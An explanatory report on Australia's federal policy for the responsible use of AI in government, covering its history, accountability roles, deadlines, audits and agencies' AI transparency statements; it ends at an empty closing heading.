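# Australia's Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government

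## Where the policy came from and whom it binds

Australia's Policy for the responsible use of AI in government sets rules that most federal departments and agencies must follow when they use artificial intelligence (AI). Version 1.1 took effect on 1 September 2024, and version 2.0 replaced it on 15 December 2025. Version 1.1 required each agency to name at least one official accountable for carrying out the policy, and to publish a statement on its use of AI. Version 2.0 keeps both duties and also requires each use of AI that meets certain criteria to have a named owner, an entry in an internal register and an assessment of the harm it might do.

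The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) writes the policy. Its annual report (Digital Transformation Agency, 2024) lists functions that include setting digital strategies, policies and standards for the whole federal government, advising ministers on technology spending and managing shared purchasing. The DTA is small for that job. Its *2024-25 Budget Estimates Briefing Pack* (2024), which officials prepared for a parliamentary hearing in May 2024, shows a budgeted staff of 271 and no additional funding for the DTA's part in the government's budget measure on safe and responsible AI.

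Of the 27 agencies that adopted AI before July 2023, 15 had no framework for governing it, according to InnovationAus' *Most federal govt agencies adopting AI without a policy*, which drew on disclosures to the Australian National Audit Office, the federal auditor. A year later, the auditor was still finding agencies that used AI without such a framework. Information Age's *Govt agencies ramp up AI but no policies in place* lists four, including Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which was by then helping to lead the government's work on AI governance.

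Some agencies tested their tools carefully. In a blind test, the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, scored a language model's summaries of 50 public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry against summaries written by people. The model's summaries missed nuance and context and included incorrect and irrelevant material. But the regulator ran this test by choice, and no rule required other agencies to do the same. The national ethics principles that agencies had shared since 2019 were voluntary.

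### The interim guidance of July 2023

Agencies already had a trial version of general advice on AI. It allowed limited experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code in response to a prompt, according to iTnews' *Government's "interim" generative AI guide emphasises low-risk use cases*. In July 2023 the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) and the industry department built on that advice with *Interim guidance for agencies on government use of generative Artificial Intelligence platforms* (2023), which dealt only with generative AI. It covered public tools such as ChatGPT, meaning those an agency had neither checked for security nor bought under contract. Staff could use these tools only where the risk of harm was low. They could not enter classified or sensitive information or large amounts of government data, use the tools to deliver services or make decisions, or put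 AI-generated code into government systems.

Three worked examples showed that a small detail could make a use unacceptable. In one, an official called Roque is writing a tender and wants to ask Google's Bard about monitor resolutions. He may ask, but he should not mention the word "tender", because together with his official email address it could reveal that his agency is about to buy.

The guidance was not binding. Staff were to follow their own agency's policy first, and the Digital Transformation Agency's announcement, *Interim guidance on generative AI for Government agencies*, presented the advice as a supplement to such policies until a whole-of-government position existed. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, welcomed the guidance but objected that it left each agency to decide what was acceptable, as GovTech Review's *AIIA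 encouraged by government agency guidance* (2023) reported. The association's chief executive, Simon Bush, wanted a compulsory framework for high-risk uses, such as assessing who is eligible for a service. He added that it was unclear whether agencies had the internal frameworks to which the guidance deferred. The audit figures support his concern, since more than half of the agencies already using AI had no such frameworks.

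Bush also objected that the guidance would not cover a system that estimated and collected debts automatically, since it would not be generative AI. He was alluding to the robodebt scheme, in which the government had averaged welfare recipients' annual incomes across fortnights and used the results to demand repayment of debts that many of them did not owe. The Australian Government's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* acknowledges that the scheme was unlawful. According to the government's formal response, the royal commission delivered its report on 7 July 2023, which was four days before Bush's remarks appeared.

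### The AI in Government Taskforce

Ministers drew the same connection when they announced an AI taskforce that September. Katy Gallagher, the minister for finance and the public service, said that AI could improve government services but that robodebt had shown how advanced technology could do harm and undermine trust (Hollingworth, 2023, *Australian government sets up 6-month AI taskforce*). InnovationAus described the taskforce as an effort to prevent a repeat of the scandal.

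The AI in Government Taskforce had started work on 7 August, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Briefing Pack 2023-24 Additional Estimates Hearing* (2024). The DTA and the industry department led it jointly. At the launch, the DTA (2023) counted 18 staff on secondment from 11 agencies of the Australian Public Service (APS), the federal civil service. The DTA's later report, *Context, data and rationale*, puts the number of agencies at 12, perhaps because one joined after the launch. The Taskforce's job was to develop a common approach to governance, risk management, skills and technical preparedness. Its term was six months, which a committee of senior officials later extended to mid-2024.

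The Taskforce's first visible product was the 22 November 2023 revision of the interim guidance. The Digital Transformation Agency (2023) summarised the new text as two "golden rules". Staff should be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions, and they should assume that anything they type into a public tool could become public. The Taskforce also reorganised the guidance to match the national ethics principles and added a principle on human, societal and environmental wellbeing. An agency's own policy still took precedence, so the revision did not resolve the AIIA's main objection.

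The Taskforce also examined what the technology could do and who sold it. Acting for the Taskforce, the DTA asked vendors about their generative AI services and received responses from 86, of which 44 were Australian. The Taskforce supported a trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365, an AI assistant built into office software, which ran from January to June 2024 with almost 7,700 staff in more than 60 agencies. It also drafted the pilot assurance framework, a process for assessing individual uses of AI, which agencies tested that spring, after the Taskforce had closed.

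The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) appears to have drafted the policy, drawing on what the Taskforce had learned before it closed on 30 June 2024. The DTA's May 2024 briefing describes the agency as "developing dedicated policy" as the Taskforce was about to close, and the annual report lists the policy among the things the DTA did next, building on the Taskforce's foundations. The DTA's *Responsible choices* (2024), published with the policy, says only that the Taskforce's outputs "directly informed" it. The May briefing came from a DTA branch called "AI Taskforce & Policy Development", so some of the same people probably worked on both the Taskforce and the policy.

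### The national framework and the launch

Australia's states and territories run most hospitals, schools and police forces, and a federal policy cannot bind them. A separate agreement, the *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government*, covers them. The federal, state and territory governments agreed on it in June 2024, after work led by the DTA and the New South Wales government. Two federal ministers and a New South Wales minister announced it on 21 June (Gallagher, Husic and Dib, 2024, *National Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Government*).

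"Assurance" here means checking, and being able to show, that a system does what it should. The framework describes practices for applying the eight national ethics principles, which include fairness, privacy, contestability and accountability. It also lists five supports that governments should consider: governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. It does not require any agency to act by a set date. It left that to each government, and the federal government released its policy eight weeks later.

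Gallagher and Husic released the policy on 15 August 2024 (*New policy for the use of AI in government*, 2024). Husic, the industry minister, called it "a first step". The introduction to version 1.1 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2024) gives two reasons for the policy: low public trust in government use of AI had slowed adoption, and agencies differed widely in how ready they were to manage the risks. AIIA (2024) supported the policy the next day. It had asked for something compulsory, and the policy has two mandatory requirements, although it carries no penalties.

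### Whom the policy binds

The policy applies to every non-corporate Commonwealth entity. Federal finance law uses this term for departments and agencies, such as the Treasury and the Australian Taxation Office, that are legally part of the Commonwealth of Australia and have no separate legal existence. The DTA only encourages corporate Commonwealth entities, which are public bodies with their own legal personality, to apply the policy.

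The policy can bind some partners in a project and not others. One example Gallagher gave at the launch was an app that identifies pests, a joint project of the agriculture department and CSIRO, the national science agency. The department must follow the policy, but CSIRO can choose whether to because it is a corporate entity. Some corporate bodies opt in. The Australian Digital Health Agency, for example, publishes a statement on its AI use, which APS AI Tracker, a website that follows such statements, records in *Australian Digital Health Agency*.

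The policy exempts the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025), the part of version 2.0 that deals with coverage, lists the members of the intelligence community. Some are exempt as a whole, including the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the Australian Signals Directorate and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission. For the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs and the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC, the exemption covers only their intelligence role and functions. Home Affairs must therefore apply the policy to its ordinary visa processing, for example. Exempt bodies may still adopt parts of the policy where this would not compromise national security.

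The case for the exemption is easy to see, since a public account of how a spy agency uses AI could help the people it watches. But Brookes pointed out in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* that the exemption leaves dozens of entities outside the policy, many of them likely to use AI in high-risk ways. One exempt agency, the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, was among the four that Information Age listed as using AI without an internal policy, and the new rules changed nothing for it.

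### What counts as AI

The policy uses the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Under this definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect the physical or a virtual world. Its goals may be stated by people or implicit in its design. Systems differ in how independently they operate and whether they keep changing after release.

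This definition covers far more than the interim guidance did. It includes chatbots and models that flag suspicious tax returns, whether the agency bought the system, built it or found it free online. The words "works out", or "infers" in the OECD's text, are hard to interpret. Robodebt's central step applied a formula that people had fixed in advance, and a program that only does that arguably infers nothing. If that reading is right, Bush's complaint about the 2023 guidance also applies to the policy, and the rules that followed would not cover the scandal that ministers cited when they set up the Taskforce. The government has treated automated decision-making as a separate problem. The DTA's report on the pilot mentions reforms then pending in the Attorney-General's Department.

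### The two versions and their deadlines

Version 2.0 leaves the coverage unchanged, but its tone is a little different. The introduction to version 1.1 placed the policy beside "mandatory guardrails" for the whole economy. The introduction to version 2.0, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), omits that phrase and refers to "accelerated and sustainable adoption". Version 2.0 still adds obligations. Besides the new duties for individual uses, agencies must now set out a strategic position on adopting AI, train all staff, and have both a process for handling AI incidents and a way for staff and the public to report safety concerns.

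Most of the new requirements came with long lead times. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) gave 15 June 2026 as the start date for the first and December 2026 for the rest. Uses already running have until 30 April 2027. As of early December 2026, only the first of the new deadlines has passed.

Version 2.0 is still current, and the APS AI Tracker was measuring agencies against it in October 2026. The main addition since its release is the AI Review Committee, an advisory body that works alongside the policy. The committee consists of six experts from across government, and its advice on high-risk uses is not binding, according to techpartner.news' *Australian government establishes committee to oversee agency AI use*.

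| Version | What agencies must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Name accountable officials | 30 November 2024 (90 days) |
| 1.1 | Publish an AI transparency statement | End of February 2025 (six months) |
| 2.0 | Set a strategic position on adopting AI | 15 June 2026 |
| 2.0 | Name an owner for each in-scope use, keep a register of these uses, train all staff and start impact assessments | 15 December 2026 |
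| 2.0 | Bring existing in-scope uses into line | 30 April 2027 |

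## Who answers for an agency's use of AI

An accountable official must answer for whether an agency carries out the policy. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, which sets the current rules for the role, an agency may appoint one person or the chair of a committee, or split the role among several officials. It may choose technology executives or people from business or policy areas. Whoever it chooses should have enough authority and influence to get the policy carried out.

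Accountable officials have five duties:

- They answer for the agency's implementation of the policy.
- They tell the DTA about new high-risk uses of AI.
- They act as the agency's contact point and respond to the DTA's requests for information.
- They take part in government-wide forums on AI, or send a delegate.
- They keep up with changes to the requirements.

The first of these concerns accountability, and the other four keep the agency in touch with the DTA and the rest of government.

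Many agencies split the role. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, gave it to a panel of three executives, according to ANU Cybernetics, which archives agencies' AI statements. The DTA has two accountable officials. According to its statement, archived in ANU Cybernetics' *Digital Transformation Agency*, the Chief Operating Officer plans and monitors implementation, the other official coordinates with other agencies, and they share tasks such as staff training. Splitting the role makes it easier to lose track of who does what. The DTA replaced its Chief Technology Officer in the second post with the head of its AI branch, but as of May 2026 the statement still assigned that post's duties to "the CTO".

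Version 1.1 had a larger gap. Under the *Standard for accountable officials* (2024) from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), the policy did not make these officials responsible for their agency's AI use cases, meaning specific applications of an AI system to achieve an objective or perform a task. If a tool for sorting applications had begun to set valid ones aside, the accountable official could have met every duty under version 1.1, and the policy would still have made nobody answerable for the tool. Agencies could fill the gap themselves, and the DTA did so by giving each of its own AI uses an executive sponsor.

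### An owner for each use

Version 2.0 drops the disclaimer and creates a second role, the accountable use case owner. Every in-scope use case must have one. A use is in scope if it meets any of the policy's criteria, such as that a failure could do more than insignificant harm. The owner must register the use with the accountable official, assess its impact, monitor it, and revalidate the assessment when required. High-risk uses bring further duties. The owner should also keep records that let an auditor trace how the system was built and changed.

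An agency can also share this role between a business area and a technology area, or reassign it as the system ages, and the owner can delegate the tasks.

The accountable official keeps the owners' names in an internal register of in-scope uses. Each entry must include:

- the use's name, reference number and description
- the type of AI, and whether the use is at the "discover", "operate" or "retire" stage
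- the owner's name and email address
- the criteria that brought the use into scope
- the risk ratings before and after safeguards, and the date of the latest assessment.

For high-risk uses, the register must also include the dates of the last and next reviews. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight*, agencies must share the register with the DTA every six months. The DTA should therefore have a list of the government's more consequential AI uses, with a name beside each. The policy does not require anyone to publish that list.

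General-purpose tools are hard to fit into this scheme. An official might use Microsoft Copilot both to tidy an email and to summarise grant applications. The Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies either treat the whole tool as one complex use case, managed according to its riskiest use, or treat each use separately, with its own owner. The first option is simpler, but one person then has to answer for whatever hundreds of colleagues do with the tool.

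IP Australia, which handles patents and trade marks, treats Copilot as a single use of AI and had allocated 608 licences for it by the end of May 2026. The Australian National Audit Office, which audited the agency's AI that year, suggested that the agency would better understand how staff use Copilot if it looked at specific tasks. The Department of Social Services already takes this approach, approving only defined uses and prohibiting all others, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*.

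The standard makes owners accountable for carrying out the assessment and monitoring, but an owner could complete every assessment on time while the system still treats people badly. The national ethics principles go further and hold that people should be accountable for the outcomes of AI systems.

### The Chief AI Officer

A third role, the Chief AI Officer, comes from the AI Plan for the Australian Public Service (the APS AI Plan), which the government released in November 2025, a few weeks before version 2.0 of the policy took effect. The plan's chapter on staff, the Digital Transformation Agency's *People*, makes Chief AI Officers responsible for driving AI adoption and arguing for change within their agencies, while accountable officials remain responsible for the governance needed to comply with the policy. The Department of Finance's *Chief AI Officers* (2025), an information pack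 for agencies, compares the two roles to an accelerator and a brake. A Chief AI Officer must be a single senior executive, whereas an accountable official can be the chair of a committee.

Of 106 non-corporate Commonwealth entities, 104 had appointed a chief AI officer by the deadline of 1 July 2026, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026). One of the two exceptions was created that day. Many of the appointments came in the last few weeks. Finance's count, which includes some corporate entities, rose from 56 on 15 June to 113 on 29 June. Most agencies were probably adding the title to someone's existing job. iTnews asked 30 agencies about their plans in December 2025. Of the 14 that answered, only three wanted a standalone officer, according to *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* (2025).

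### Can one person do both jobs?

Finance prefers agencies to appoint different people to the two roles, though the plan allows smaller agencies to combine them. Finance advised that anyone who holds both will have to manage the tension of being "both advocate and guardian", and that the agency should explain how.

Finance's pack also lists the drawbacks of appointing the accountable official as Chief AI Officer. The main one is that such a person might be too cautious and stifle innovation. The opposite danger seems at least as serious, because an official whose job is to spread the use of AI has a reason to see a doubtful use as safe. Combining the roles also leaves nobody of equal standing to object.

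IP Australia made the best case for combining the two roles. It appointed its Deputy Director General to both and told the Australian National Audit Office that appointing two officials would "set up a dichotomy" at odds with its approach to risk. The argument has some merit, because someone who wants the benefits and must also answer for the harm is less likely to push recklessly or block everything.

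The table shows how five agencies have arranged the roles. The agriculture department's entry comes from ANU Cybernetics' *Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry*. The entries for foreign affairs and the corporate regulator show plans that iTnews reported in December 2025.

| Agency | Accountable official | Chief AI Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry | Chief Information and Security Officer | Chief Digital and Data Officer |
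| Department of Social Services | Chief Information Officer | An executive in the top band of the senior executive service |
| Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade | Chief Information Officer | An executive who reports to the Chief Information Officer |
| Australian Securities and Investments Commission | Senior Executive Leader, Data Analytics and AI | The same person (expected) |
| IP Australia | Deputy Director General | The same person |

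Agriculture comes closest to what Finance asked for. Its Chief Digital and Data Officer gave up the role of accountable official and became the Chief AI Officer, while the security chief took over governance.

Appointing different people as accountable official and Chief AI Officer does not always make them independent of each other. iTnews criticised the arrangement at the foreign affairs department because the Chief AI Officer is supposed to challenge the accountable official, who is also their boss. This is still better for safety than the reverse, because the accountable official has the more cautious role and makes the final decision. At Social Services, the Chief AI Officer may well outrank the accountable official.

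The Australian Digital Health Agency describes its two officials as working "in tandem" to balance innovation with accountability, trust and safety, according to the APS AI Tracker. That description doesn't settle who prevails if they disagree, but under Finance's pack, Chief AI Officers work within the risk limits that accountable officials set. Giving both roles to one person removes that check, so it is safer where someone else reviews each use. IP Australia has a panel of legal, security and risk specialists for such reviews, but in April 2026 it said it had paused the panel's work on tools already in use.

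### How far agencies have got

The best evidence on version 1.1 comes from *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026), a study by university researchers of 110 agencies' AI transparency statements. Eleven agencies did not mention having an accountable official, although eight of them were using AI. Seven more mentioned an official but gave no role or contact details. Some of these agencies may have named their official to the DTA without telling the public, and some were not bound by the policy. The figures therefore show whether a member of the public could find out whom to ask, not whether an official existed. The Australian Research Council, by contrast, publishes its official's name, phone number and email address.

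The Department of Social Services is unusually candid about its compliance with version 2.0, publishing a table of its progress in its transparency statement. In January 2026 the table showed most items as "in development", according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. By 20 October the department had marked its AI strategy, staff training and Chief AI Officer as compliant. Four items were still in development, all due on 1 December: use case owners, the internal register, the assessment of individual uses, and the wider processes for responsible use. The department described its governance structure as "substantially implemented". It had also dropped an earlier promise that every AI use would have approved performance indicators.

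IP Australia was in a similar position when the auditor reported in mid-2026. Of its 30 AI tools in use, 13 had finished risk assessments, five had drafts and 12 had nothing documented. Its registers did not yet show which uses were in scope, and six commercial generative AI tools were missing from its records. Its internal AI policy did not define use case owners or their duties. The agency still had months to fix this, and the auditor judged its use of AI in the patent process "largely effective" overall. IP Australia has used AI since 2018 and has thought about governance for longer than most agencies, so those with less experience may be further behind, although they also have fewer old tools to assess.

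There appears to be no public count of how many agencies are ready for the December deadline. These two cases suggest that agencies find it much easier to appoint officials and write strategies than to assign responsibility for each system.

### Who checks

The DTA collects agencies' notifications and registers but, as Weatherall and colleagues point out, neither the policy nor its transparency standard sets out any consequence for a breach. Courts are unlikely to impose one, because in judicial review, where a court decides whether the government acted lawfully, Australian judges have traditionally been reluctant to grant a remedy when an agency broke a policy rather than a statute. A person harmed by an AI-assisted decision could still challenge the decision under the law that governs it, but the lack of an impact assessment would probably not be enough to win.

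That leaves the auditor and Parliament. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (24 February 2025) was the first major audit of AI governance. It found the Tax Office's arrangements only "partly effective" when the office had 43 AI models in production, according to IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals*. The Tax Office agreed to all seven recommendations, and its commitments included clearer communication about accountability, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian tax agency to implement audit report's recommendations on AI governance* (2025).

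This audit provides little evidence about whether the policy works, because it appeared about six months after version 1.1 took effect and some of the arrangements it covered were older. *ANAO releases audit report into ATO's arrangements for AI* (Wilson, 2025) describes one of these, the Tax Office's December 2023 rules on public generative AI tools. The auditor's whole-of-government figures for 2023–24 also predate the policy. In that year, 64 per cent of the entities that used AI had internal policies on its use, but only 27 per cent had policies on checking it.

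The IP Australia audit is better evidence, since the auditors did much of their work after version 2.0 took effect. Audits like this are thorough but slow and expensive, so most agencies can expect to go years without one. This one cost about A$450,000, and auditing 100 agencies the same way would cost about A$45 million.

Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit held an inquiry into public sector AI and reported in early 2025, between the two versions of the policy. The Parliament of Australia's *Report 510: Proceed with caution* warned that without effective and coordinated governance, AI would soon outpace the government's ability to control it. The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* covers mandatory rules across the public service, compulsory training, clear limits on AI's part in decisions, and who should enforce any new rules. Version 2.0 of the policy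 goes some way towards these recommendations but does not name an enforcer. According to the Australian National Audit Office, the government had not responded to the report as of June 2026.

### A policy or a law

The main argument for keeping the rules in a policy is that a policy can be changed quickly. The DTA took about 15 months to replace version 1.1 and close its gap on individual uses, without a vote in Parliament. AI changes month by month, so rules that are hard to amend could soon be out of date. A policy without penalties may also make agencies more candid. The DTA tells agencies that reporting a high-risk use is not meant to stop them from adopting it, and an agency that feared a fine might be tempted to rate the risk lower. The Chief AI Officer appointments also show that agencies will meet a deadline without a legal threat.

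Those appointments were easy to make and count. The new duties for individual uses take more work, and the registers that would show whether agencies have done it are internal. Weatherall and colleagues argue that more may be needed if high-level guidance does not produce accountability, and they urge the DTA to consider what should happen when agencies do not comply. A statute could give people a remedy, bind the corporate entities that the policy only encourages to comply, and stop a future government from quietly weakening the rules. In November 2024 a Senate committee on AI recommended legislation for high-risk uses, along with a right to ask how decisions are made when they are substantially automated. The Australian National Audit Office's summary of the government's April 2026 response lists promises to prevent harm and to make automated decision-making transparent, but no such law.

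The case for legislation looks stronger for uses that affect people's rights or payments than for office tools, because a person who could lose a benefit through a mistake needs a remedy more than the agency needs flexibility. Legislation and policy can also work together. A short statute could set out who must answer and what people can demand, and a policy could supply the detail. Parliament has already taken a small step in this direction by amending the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Act, including many federal agencies, will have to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies.

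## What agencies must tell the public, and what they have told it

The new privacy duty covers only certain automated decisions. For everything else an agency does with AI, the public depends mainly on the AI transparency statement, which the policy has required since February 2025. Under the current version of the DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, each statement must include:

- why the agency uses AI, or why it does not
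- the kinds of AI use it has, classified by usage pattern and domain
- whether the public may interact directly with AI or its outputs, and briefly how
- whether AI may significantly affect the public, and briefly how
- how the agency monitors and maintains its systems
- the safeguards that protect staff and the public
- an overview of the agency's compliance with the policy
- contact details for enquiries and safety concerns
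- the date of the last update.

Agencies must write the statement in plain language and review it at least once a year, or sooner if their approach changes significantly or the text becomes inaccurate.

The DTA's *Appendix D* lists seven usage patterns, which are the kinds of task the AI performs: decision-making and administrative action, analytics, strategic support, workplace productivity, workflow automation, image processing, and coding. The six domains, or areas of government work, are service delivery; compliance and fraud detection; law enforcement, intelligence and security; policy and legal; scientific; and corporate and enabling. For example, a system that spots pests in photographs of cargo would count as image processing in the scientific domain.

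The decision-making pattern covers both AI that refuses a licence and AI that only gives an official a risk score to consider. In August 2026, the workplace regulator's statement, reproduced in APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman*, included a grid of patterns and domains with "internal use" marked where decision-making meets compliance and fraud detection. The regulator added that staff make all the decisions. A reader can tell from this that AI contributes to compliance work, but not whether it ranks complaints, summarises evidence or estimates unpaid wages. The DTA does not require agencies to list individual uses, although they may publish their registers.

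### Whether every agency has published

In November 2025 the DTA gave Weatherall and colleagues a list of 92 entities that it considered bound by the policy, and it recorded all of them as having published an AI transparency statement. Outside researchers came up with different numbers.

| Who counted | When | Statements | Entities without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | November 2025 | 92 | None |
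| Weatherall and colleagues | August to November 2025 | 110 | 30 that the policy might bind |
| Pan and colleagues | November 2025 | 101 | 72 |
| DTA | March 2026 | 94, plus 20 voluntary | None |

The counts differ mainly because nobody outside the DTA knew which entities had to publish a statement. Weatherall and colleagues could find no public list, so they started with one supplied by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees privacy and freedom of information. Adding names from the DTA's list brought the total to 208 entities, and they found no statement for 100 of them. They then excluded clearly exempt entities, such as courts and intelligence agencies, and any that another agency's statement might cover, which left 30.

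Those 30 include the Reserve Bank and the National Disability Insurance Agency, which were not in breach because the policy does not bind corporate Commonwealth entities. The researchers also found 23 entities that had published statements but were missing from the DTA's list, and thought the policy probably bound most of them. At least one, Food Standards Australia New Zealand, had a good reason to be missing, because it is a corporate entity that adopted the policy voluntarily, according to APS AI Tracker's *Food Standards Australia New Zealand*.

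In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a longer list. They searched the websites of 173 entities for a page titled "AI Transparency Statement", or something very close, and found 101 (58 per cent). They described these entities as non-corporate Commonwealth entities, but Information Age counted only 106 of those in mid-2026. The list must therefore have included many bodies that had no duty to publish, so the 58 per cent is not a compliance rate.

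The DTA's count also had problems. Its list of 92 included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which ceased operations in 2014, according to the government's directory. Weatherall and colleagues could find no website or statement for it. The list also included five bodies that serve Parliament, which the researchers consider outside the policy. A small number of entities published late because the DTA, as it acknowledges, did not reach them until 26 March 2025, almost four weeks after the deadline. The two it names, both of which help set accounting and auditing standards, complied the next day.

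Nearly every agency that the policy binds has probably now published something. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whom it binds.

### Whether people could find the statements

Weatherall and colleagues began searching for the statements in August 2025, six months after the deadline, as a technically skilled member of the public might. They wrote code that ran repeated Google searches for suitably titled pages on government websites. The first attempt retrieved the text of only 29 statements, and a refined version found 110 links. They then searched the agencies' websites one at a time, first with code and then by hand, and found 101 statements. The DTA had recommended that agencies link to their statement from the menu that appears on every page, but very few did.

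The DTA could have made this much easier, because agencies had to send it a link whenever they published or updated a statement. After the researchers reported their first results in October 2025, the DTA contacted them and shared its list of names, but not the links. Their full report in February 2026 recommended putting every statement in one place.

The DTA (2026) opened a central register of agencies' AI transparency statements on its website on 31 March, which largely solves the problem of finding them. But the register has no version history, according to APS AI Tracker's *About this tracker*, so it doesn't show what an agency used to say.

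### What a reader can learn

The statements are short but hard to read. Pan and colleagues found a median length of 498 words, about a ninth the length of popular mobile apps' privacy policies. The median reading level, estimated with a standard formula based on word and sentence length, was just above grade 14, or about two years of university. The app policies scored almost the same.

The researchers also had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, mark each statement on four points from the government's style manual. The average was 1.55 out of 4. Every statement passed on inclusive language and 52 per cent passed on addressing the reader with words such as "you" and "we", but only 5 per cent passed on avoiding jargon and none on using simple words. The marking was harsh, since it counted "assess" and "prepare" as bureaucratic. A researcher who marked ten of the statements by hand mostly agreed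 with the model, but ten is a small sample. Comparing the statements with other documents is more useful than the score itself. GPT-5 gave 50 other documents from the same websites an average of 1.84, so the AI transparency statements scored slightly worse than the government's usual prose.

Agencies wrote most about compliance with regulations, which every statement mentioned, in about eight passages on average. Only 74 per cent of statements covered AI's impact on the public. Weatherall and colleagues found that 14 of the 110 statements in their own set did not address human oversight, and half of those 14 came from agencies that were using AI.

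Fourteen of the 110 entities said they used no AI, and the researchers could not tell whether another five did. The eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, wrote that the office "may employ AI" in various corporate functions, which could refer to present or future use. The Australian Federal Police wrote about using AI to "enrich data", which, the researchers point out, could mean cleaning up a recording or predicting who might commit a crime. Many agencies said they were only running trials and would publish details later, although the standard made no exception for trials.

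### The Treasury and IP Australia

The Treasury's statement shows how an agency can follow the rules and still tell the public very little. The Treasury wrote that it did not use AI in ways that the public might interact with directly, or that might significantly affect them, "without human intervention". Weatherall and colleagues identified three possible meanings:

- The public does not interact directly with the Treasury's AI.
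- The AI may affect the public, but not significantly.
- The public does interact with the AI, or it does affect them significantly, but a person intervenes.

An agency could write the same sentence if it used AI only to tidy emails, or if it used AI to rank grant applications and an official signed off each result.

The DTA's wording caused this problem. An earlier version of its *Standard for AI transparency statements* combined direct interaction, significant impact and the absence of human review in a single requirement, which 19 of the 110 statements repeated or paraphrased. The DTA has since separated interaction from impact and removed the words about human review, so the agency that uses AI to rank grant applications should now have to disclose that use even if an official checks every result.

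That is a real improvement, but the researchers also asked for a separate report of decisions made with no person involved, and it leaves that out. The usage patterns don't identify those decisions, because the decision-making pattern covers both AI that decides and AI that advises.

IP Australia was much clearer, disclosing that a fully automated tool for checking trade marks interacts directly with the public. People preparing an application can therefore know which tool is AI and that no person reviews its answer, and can decide whether to get advice elsewhere. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' statement, in the ANU Cybernetics archive, was similarly specific about a generative AI chatbot that answered questions about its August 2025 Census Test.

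Agencies that deal with vulnerable people tend to describe what they do not use AI for. Services Australia, for example, wrote that it did not use AI to process claims and that people made the final decisions. Pan and colleagues found that such agencies rarely explain how human review works, such as how often staff step in. Without that detail, the public cannot tell whether reviewers simply approve everything.

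Weatherall and colleagues want the government to publish a list of AI uses alongside the statements. Britain, Amsterdam and Helsinki already have public registers like this. The extra work would be modest, since Australian agencies must keep internal registers anyway. Some entries would have to stay private, because a detailed account of a fraud-detection model could help people evade it, but most would pose no such risk.

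### How the statements have changed

Both studies captured the statements at a single time. The APS AI Tracker has tracked changes to them since 11 November 2025, when Ben Swift of the Australian National University started it while in the audience at the launch of the APS AI Plan. A program saves a copy of every statement each day and records any change (Swift, 2025, *APS AI Tracker*). By June 2026 the tracker had recorded 436 changes and held statements from 112 of the 126 agencies it followed.

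A language model, most recently Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, summarises and codes the changes. It can make mistakes, but the site also shows the altered words, so readers can check its work. The record's late start is a larger problem. APS AI Tracker's *Reading the data* warns that the record misses the statements' first nine months, when agencies were borrowing wording from one another. Many took most of their wording from the DTA's own statement.

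The Department of Veterans' Affairs has changed its statement often. According to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*, a rewrite in February 2026 disclosed new uses of AI, including software that analyses the text of veterans' claims, but dropped the commitment to review the statement annually or after significant changes. The department still made four more substantive updates by the end of October, when it promised to revise the statement as it adopted more AI. It also seems to have been publishing voluntarily, since Weatherall and colleagues place it in the exempt defence portfolio.

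The department's classification of its AI use is more questionable. In August it stopped listing "decision-making and administrative action" among its usage patterns, according to the tracker's coding. By October it was using a Microsoft tool to extract information from emails and help triage claims, and the DTA gives case triage as an example of that pattern.

Several agencies have narrowed earlier promises about dealing with the public:

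- The election authority had promised not to use AI in any interaction with the public. Since August 2026 it has ruled out only AI that independently gives authoritative advice or makes decisions, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Electoral Commission*.
- The education department dropped a commitment that people contacting it would not meet a chatbot, and removed its examples of AI uses in the same April 2026 rewrite, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*.
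- The media regulator had said it had no plans for AI that the public might interact with directly. In June 2026 it changed this to say that it does not currently deploy any, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority*.

None of these changes breaks the policy, which lets agencies use AI with the public as long as they disclose it. An agency that plans to introduce a chatbot should change its statement first. But someone who read the old promise has no reason to check the statement again, and the DTA's register would show only the new text.

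Other changes made statements more useful. The home affairs department replaced its 2025 statement with one that names SmartGate, the automated passport gates at airports, as its only public-facing AI, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*. According to APS AI Tracker's *Geoscience Australia*, the national geological agency also added details of its training and risk assessment in May 2026, but it removed its contact point for AI enquiries, which the standard requires.

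### Whether the statements cover version 2.0

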